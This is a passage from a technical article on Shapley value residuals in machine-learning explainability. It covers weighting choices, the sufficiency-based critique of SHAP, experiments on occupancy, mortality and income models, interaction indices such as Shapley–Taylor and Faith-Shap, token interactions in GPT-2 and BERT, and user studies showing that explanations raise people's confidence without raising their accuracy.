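| Residual norm, each right-glove owner | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Scaled norm, left-glove owner | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Scaled norm, each right-glove owner | 0.65 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, all three players' residuals have the same length. With the other weights they don't, so even a comparison between features can depend on the choice of weights. The weights don't affect whether a residual is zero, because it is zero exactly when the player's partial gradient is the gradient of some game.

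The choice of weights matters more as the number of features grows. Shapley's formula gives each position in the order the same total weight, so with 20 features, the contribution i makes when it joins first gets one twentieth of the weight in its Shapley value. That contribution lies on one of i's 524,288 edges, so equal weighting gives it only 1/524,288 of the weight. Almost all of the residual's length then depends on sets of around ten features.

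Suppose one of 20 features adds 11 when it joins first and 1 to every other set. Its Shapley value is (11 + 19)/20 = 1.5, which is 50% more than it adds to almost every set. Its residual has length 9.5 and its partial gradient has length 724, so the scaled norm is 0.013. By that measure the feature acts almost entirely on its own, yet a third of its Shapley value comes from the extra 10 it adds only when no other feature is present.

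The weights in Shapley's own formula also treat all features alike, and they would give the first position a weight of one twentieth here too. They are a natural alternative if the residual is meant to describe how much a feature's contributions vary around the average that the user sees. Under any weights, a threshold such as "trust values whose scaled norm is below 0.1" would need a justification that the theory does not provide.

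### Is the game itself the problem?

A group of logicians led by Joao Marques-Silva has a different explanation for misleading Shapley values. They start with a strict definition of which features matter to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

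Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared relevance with exact Shapley values for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables, with every input equally likely. For 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero Shapley value for at least one of the 16 inputs. For about 62%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at some input, and for 11.9%, a relevant feature had a value of 0. These percentages count a function as faulty if it fails at even one input. Relevant features with a value of 0 occur in about 4% of the roughly one million pairs of function and input. Huang and Marques-Silva list both papers by Kumar and colleagues among works that "do not identify fundamental flaws".

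A later example is small enough to check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, explain the following model at (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once x₁ = 1, the prediction is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. The average prediction is ¾. Fixing x₁ first raises it by ¼, and fixing x₁ after x₂ lowers it by ¼. These changes average to 0, which is x₁'s Shapley value, while the irrelevant x₂ gets ¼. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar cases with continuous models to answer the objection that only artificial, discrete models behave this way.

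Residuals do better on these cases than the 2023 dismissal suggests. In the table above, both features have a residual of length ¼. The scaled norm is 0.71 for x₁, which is the maximum with two features, and 0.5 for x₂. An irrelevant feature with a nonzero Shapley value always has a nonzero residual in the interventional game. Changing an irrelevant feature alone cannot change the prediction, so the feature adds 0 when it joins last. If its Shapley value is not 0, it must add something when it joins earlier, so its contributions vary and its residual is not 0.

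For the Boolean functions, a relevant feature with a Shapley value of 0 also has a non-zero residual. When predictions are 0 or 1, a set is sufficient exactly when the average prediction with that set fixed equals the prediction. Adding a relevant feature turns some insufficient set into a sufficient one and so changes the average prediction. The feature's Shapley value can then be 0 only if its contributions to different sets cancel out. Every irrelevant feature with a non-zero value and every relevant feature with a value of 0 in the 2023 count therefore has a non-zero residual.

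The residual is therefore sensitive but imprecise. It is nonzero for both features of the two-feature model and does not identify x₁ as the one that determines the prediction. With real-valued predictions, it can also be zero for a relevant feature. In f₂ at (1, 0, 1), x₂ is relevant because fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees the prediction and fixing x₁ alone does not, yet its Shapley value and residual are both 0.

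Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, propose to keep Shapley's formula and replace the game. They argue that the flaws result solely from defining v(S) as an expected prediction. Their alternative is

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An irrelevant feature never makes a set sufficient, so it always gets 0, and a relevant feature always gets more than 0. In the two-feature model, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In f₂ at (1, 0, 1), x₁ and x₂ get ½ each. The new game also corrects the university admissions example. Neither gender nor department guarantees the decision alone, so each gets ½ for all four kinds of applicant, including the rejected applicant whose gender previously had a value of 0.

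The repair has a drawback, which is clearest in a linear model such as 100x₁ + x₂. If the prediction must stay exactly the same, neither feature is sufficient without the other, so each gets ½ even though one coefficient is 100 times the other. Kumar and colleagues considered this equal split in 2020 and found it uninformative for linear models. Marques-Silva and colleagues allow a tolerance for small changes in the prediction, which reduces the problem but makes the scores depend on the tolerance. The new scores also have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

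The experimental case for the new game is weaker than the logical one. Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, a tool that tests sufficiency on a sample of inputs, and compared its rankings with those of the SHAP software on 11 datasets. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 that concentrates on the top five features. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, about 0.7 and 0.5 on two small Boolean datasets, and at most 0.43 on the other eight, including 0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which overstates the result for the three smallest datasets. The larger problem is that the two tools compute different games, so they should disagree, and this counts against SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. Létoffé and colleagues do accept it, and they call for reassessing the main conclusions of the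 many publications that rely on SHAP.

Residuals cannot settle this dispute, because computing one requires choosing a game first. They remain informative if the new game is adopted. In the admissions example under vₐ, each feature adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so each residual has length ½. It also would not make sense to prefer the game with the smaller residuals. A game that assigned 1 to every set containing x₁ and 0 to every other set would have residuals of 0 for any model, even though it would not explain any of them.

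## The paper's experiments and later work

Most of the examples so far are small models built to make a point. Kumar and colleagues also computed residuals for three models trained on real data, to illustrate what users can learn about a model from its residuals.

### Three models trained on real data

The main experiment uses 20,560 records of sensor readings and times to predict whether anyone is in an office room. Kumar and colleagues trained a decision tree with a maximum depth of 3 on 75% of the records, using only the light level and the hour. On the remaining records, the tree had an ROC-AUC of 0.991, meaning it ranked a random record of the occupied room above a random record of the empty room 99.1% of the time. They then computed interventional Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 test records, averaging over 50 background rows.

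In one cluster of records, the Shapley value of light was close to 0 but its scaled residual norm was high. One of these records has an hour of 10 and a light level of 320:

| Features fixed | Average predicted probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.24 |
| Hour = 10 | 0.25 |
| Light = 320 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.01 |

Light adds 0.16 if it joins first and −0.24 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −0.04. By the two-feature rule, its residual has length 0.20, half the size of the joint effect of −0.40. The scaled norm is 0.69, just short of the maximum of 0.71. A user who saw only the −0.04 might conclude that light hardly matters here, but at hour 10 this light level takes the predicted probability from 0.25 down to 0.01. (The paper's prose gives the final prediction as 0.25. Its diagram of the game gives 0.01, the only value that fits the contributions printed beside it.)

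Kumar and colleagues put two larger experiments in the appendix. In one, they used 9,932 records from NHANES, an American health survey, and trained a survival model of 5,000 boosted trees on seven variables, including age, sex and blood pressure. They explained 1,000 test cases with 100 background rows. Higher systolic blood pressure and being male both raised predicted mortality. The scaled residual norms for blood pressure were high among middle-aged people, whatever their reading, and those for sex were high among middle-aged men. Kumar and colleagues suggest that blood pressure, sex and age may interact in the model. That is a reasonable guess, but a feature's residual norm doesn't show which other features it interacts with, and the model used four other variables.

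The other experiment used the Adult Income data, 48,842 census records from 1994, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model was a random forest of 10 trees on 13 variables, with an ROC-AUC of 0.857. Kumar and colleagues explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases, using 25 background rows. The Shapley values for sex were mostly near 0 for both men and women. However, the residuals for sex were low for nearly all men, while almost the only women with low residuals were those living with a civilian husband. This difference would matter to an auditor looking for sex discrimination, who might conclude from the Shapley values alone that sex is a minor factor for everyone.

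None of these experiments has a known right answer, so the results illustrate the measure without testing it. For example, the only way to know how much sex and marital status interact in the random forest is through calculations like this one. Kumar and colleagues also did not compare residuals with other methods. They argue that a comparison needs a clear objective, and that residuals measure what Shapley values lose rather than offering a rival explanation.

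That is reasonable, but the paper also offers residuals as a warning, and this use can be tested. One could train models with known interactions and count how often a large residual accompanies a Shapley value that is misleading about the effect of changing the feature, and how often it is a false alarm.

### Which features interact

A non-zero residual shows that a feature interacts with something. To find out with what, one can use an interaction index, which gives a number to each pair or larger group of features. The usual building block for a pair is the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins a set T:

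$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

The Shapley interaction index, for which Grabisch and Roubens gave axioms in 1999, averages this quantity over all sets T that contain neither feature. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2025) interprets a positive index as a sign that two features complement each other and a negative one as a sign that they are redundant. In the office example the index is −0.40. In f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), it is 2 for the pair {2, 3} and 0 for the other two pairs, so it shows which features interact and the direction of their joint effect. However, it produces a longer list than the residual norms do, since 20 features have 20 residual norms but 190 pairs.

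If no interaction in a game involves more than two features, the residual norms follow from the Shapley values and the pair indices. Each partner j adds a loop to i's residual on every square of the hypercube where i and j join. There are 2ⁿ⁻² such squares, and the loops for different partners are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Writing I_ij for the index of a pair and φᵢ for the Shapley value,

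$$\|r_i\|^2=2^{\,n-4}\sum_{j\ne i}I_{ij}^2,\qquad \left(\frac{\|r_i\|}{\|\nabla_i v\|}\right)^2=\frac{\sum_j I_{ij}^2}{8\phi_i^2+2\sum_j I_{ij}^2}.$$

For light, the second formula gives 0.16/(0.0128 + 0.32) = 0.48, whose square root is the 0.69 found above. A feature with a Shapley value of 0.01 and a single joint effect of 0.1 would have the same scaled norm, although its joint effect is only a quarter as large as light's. A scaled norm can therefore be misread, because a high value can come from a strong interaction or from a small Shapley value. This also applies to the middle-aged patients in the mortality experiment.

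Interactions among three or more features are harder to summarise, and researchers have proposed several indices that treat them differently. The reason, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain, is that Shapley's four axioms no longer single out one answer when groups get scores as well. Take a game that is worth 1 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, and suppose that we want scores for single features and pairs only:

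| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The scores in the first row add up to more than the game is worth, so they can't be shares of the prediction. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal designed the Shapley–Taylor index to avoid this. The user picks a maximum group size, called the order. Groups of that size get their joint effect averaged over all the sequences in which players can join, and smaller groups get only the effect they have when nothing else is present. Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest groups too much. Their index, Faith-Shap, consists of the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the game. They weight the fit so that the index reduces to the Shapley value when the order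 is 1.

Kumar and colleagues use a three-player game of this kind to distinguish residuals from the Shapley–Taylor index. If the order is 3 instead of 2, every pair scores 0 because no pair is worth anything on its own. A user might conclude that a and c don't interact, even though a adds 0 to {c} and 1 to {b, c}. The residual of a is non-zero, which reveals the interaction. The residual of the group {a, b} is also non-zero, which shows that the group interacts with c.

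The contrast is correct but smaller than it sounds. At order 3 the index also gives the group {a, b, c} a score of 1, so it misleads only users who stop at the pairs, because the whole list shows which features interact.

Kumar and colleagues also prove a link in the other direction. If any member of a group has a residual of 0, the group's Shapley–Taylor score is 0 whenever the group is smaller than the order (Lemma 3). A feature with a residual of 0 adds the same amount to every set, so its contributions cancel in the group's joint effect. The lemma as printed covers groups of any size, but it holds only for groups of at least two features. In f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ at (1, 1, 1), every residual is 0, but each feature on its own scores 1.

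The converse fails because opposite effects can cancel when an interaction index averages them, as they can in a Shapley value. Let v({a, b}) = 1 and v({a, b, c}) = −1, with every other set worth 0. The joint effect of a and b is 1 without c and −1 with it, so their Shapley interaction index is 0. The contribution of a still varies with the set it joins, so its residual is non-zero.

### Additive models and faster estimates

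Later work has clarified when Shapley values are enough. A generalised additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, and a GAM of order n also allows functions of up to n features. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) introduced n-Shapley Values and proved that these, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap all recover the parts of any GAM whose order is no higher than their own. Ordinary Shapley values are the case of order 1, and in the interventional game they recover an additive model even if the features are dependent. This agrees with Lemma 1 of the 2021 paper, which states that all the residuals of such a model are 0.

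The interaction order needed in practice depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg report that one of their examples, a random forest predicting income, relies on interactions of very high order, although Pelegrina and colleagues cite them for the claim that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. For a model like this random forest, a list of pairwise interactions would leave out much of what the residuals measure.

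In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) work with the conditional game and suggest a check that takes less computation than either, which is to train a GAM on the same data as the model in question. They say users can generally trust SHAP on that dataset if the GAM matches the model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, and should be wary if it falls short. The check doesn't require 2ⁿ sets of features, but it gives one result for the whole dataset, while residuals give one for each feature and prediction.

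It can also pass a model with large residuals. The model x₁ + 3x₂ is additive, so a GAM reproduces it perfectly, yet its conditional residuals at (1, 1) are large when the two features are strongly correlated. Under Enouen and Liu's theorems, some additive models still produce interactions in the conditional game when features are correlated.

Researchers have made more progress on computing interaction indices than on computing residuals. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit a polynomial with interaction terms to a sample of feature sets, then divide each interaction's coefficient equally among its features to estimate the Shapley values. (In the Faith-Shap row of the table above, −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 gives each feature its Shapley value of 1/3.) Many KernelSHAP programs pair each set they sample with its complement. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco explained why this works so well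 by proving that it gives exactly the same estimates as fitting all the pairwise interactions.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate the interaction indices themselves. Their method, ProxySHAP, trains boosted trees on a sample of feature sets to predict each set's value, then computes the trees' interactions exactly. An optional second step corrects for the trees' errors, and they recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the best earlier methods, and it ran on games with more than 1,000 features, far too many to compute exact residuals. When pairs account for nearly all the interaction in a game, the formula above would convert these estimates into approximate residual norms with little extra computation.

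### Interactions in language and speech

In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) cite the residual as a way to compute how far a model departs from the assumptions behind Shapley values. They did not use it because they considered the computation prohibitive for language models. A passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest they used, has about 10¹⁵ subsets.

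They turned to a pairwise measure based on the Shapley–Taylor index. For two tokens, they ran the model on the full passage, with each token masked separately, and with both masked, then combined the four outputs as in Δᵢⱼ. Every other token stays in place, so the measure captures the interaction in one context, whereas the full index averages over many.

Singhvi and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, which predicts the next token from those before it, and to BERT, which fills in a hidden token using the text on both sides. In both models, tokens closer in a sentence's grammar tended to interact more, even at equal distances in the text. The link was stronger in BERT. BERT also showed stronger interactions between words in the same fixed expression, such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from its separate words. In a speech model, neighbouring sounds interacted more around a boundary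 between a consonant and a vowel than around one between two consonants. This fits phonetics, since the surrounding consonants shape how a vowel sounds.

Unlike the results of the 2021 experiments, these results can be compared with an outside standard, what linguists already know. They support using interaction measures to find general patterns in a model, but they are weaker evidence about single predictions because Singhvi and colleagues averaged over many passages and recordings.

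### What users do with explanations

Studies of SHAP's users give some reason to doubt that people would understand a warning and act on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model trained on the Adult Income data, along with either SHAP or a tool for displaying GAMs. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six kinds of problem the exercise covered, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

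Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those who used SHAP answered factual questions about the charts less accurately than those who used the GAM tool, and reported a higher mental load. Some participants saw manipulated charts in which the least important features appeared as the most important. They were less confident in the model than people who saw the real charts, but about as willing to deploy it. The comparison between tools is imperfect because SHAP explained a different model from the GAM, though the two models were almost equally accurate.

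In a more recent study of fraud detection, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews on five datasets. Each case came with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or with no explanation, in random order. No kind reliably improved decision accuracy, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional Shapley values multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by 1.58 and the odds of a correct decision by 0.99. Interventional Shapley values multiplied these odds by 1.11 and 0.76, neither of which differed significantly from 1.

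The confidence result is firmer than the accuracy result, because the margins of error on accuracy are wide enough to allow for a moderate gain or loss. The explanations were also fast approximations. In the benchmarks, the approximate conditional explanations had the same top feature as a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, so some analysts probably saw the wrong feature ranked first. Even so, people who become more confident without becoming more accurate are the users Kumar and colleagues hoped to warn.

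Neither study showed residuals to anyone. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues called user studies of residuals critical, because practitioners might find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values, but no such study appears to have followed. A future study could adapt the fraud experiment by showing some analysts residuals beside the Shapley values, on cases chosen so that some of the Shapley values mislead. The researchers would then check whether confidence falls on the misleading cases and stays the same on the rest.
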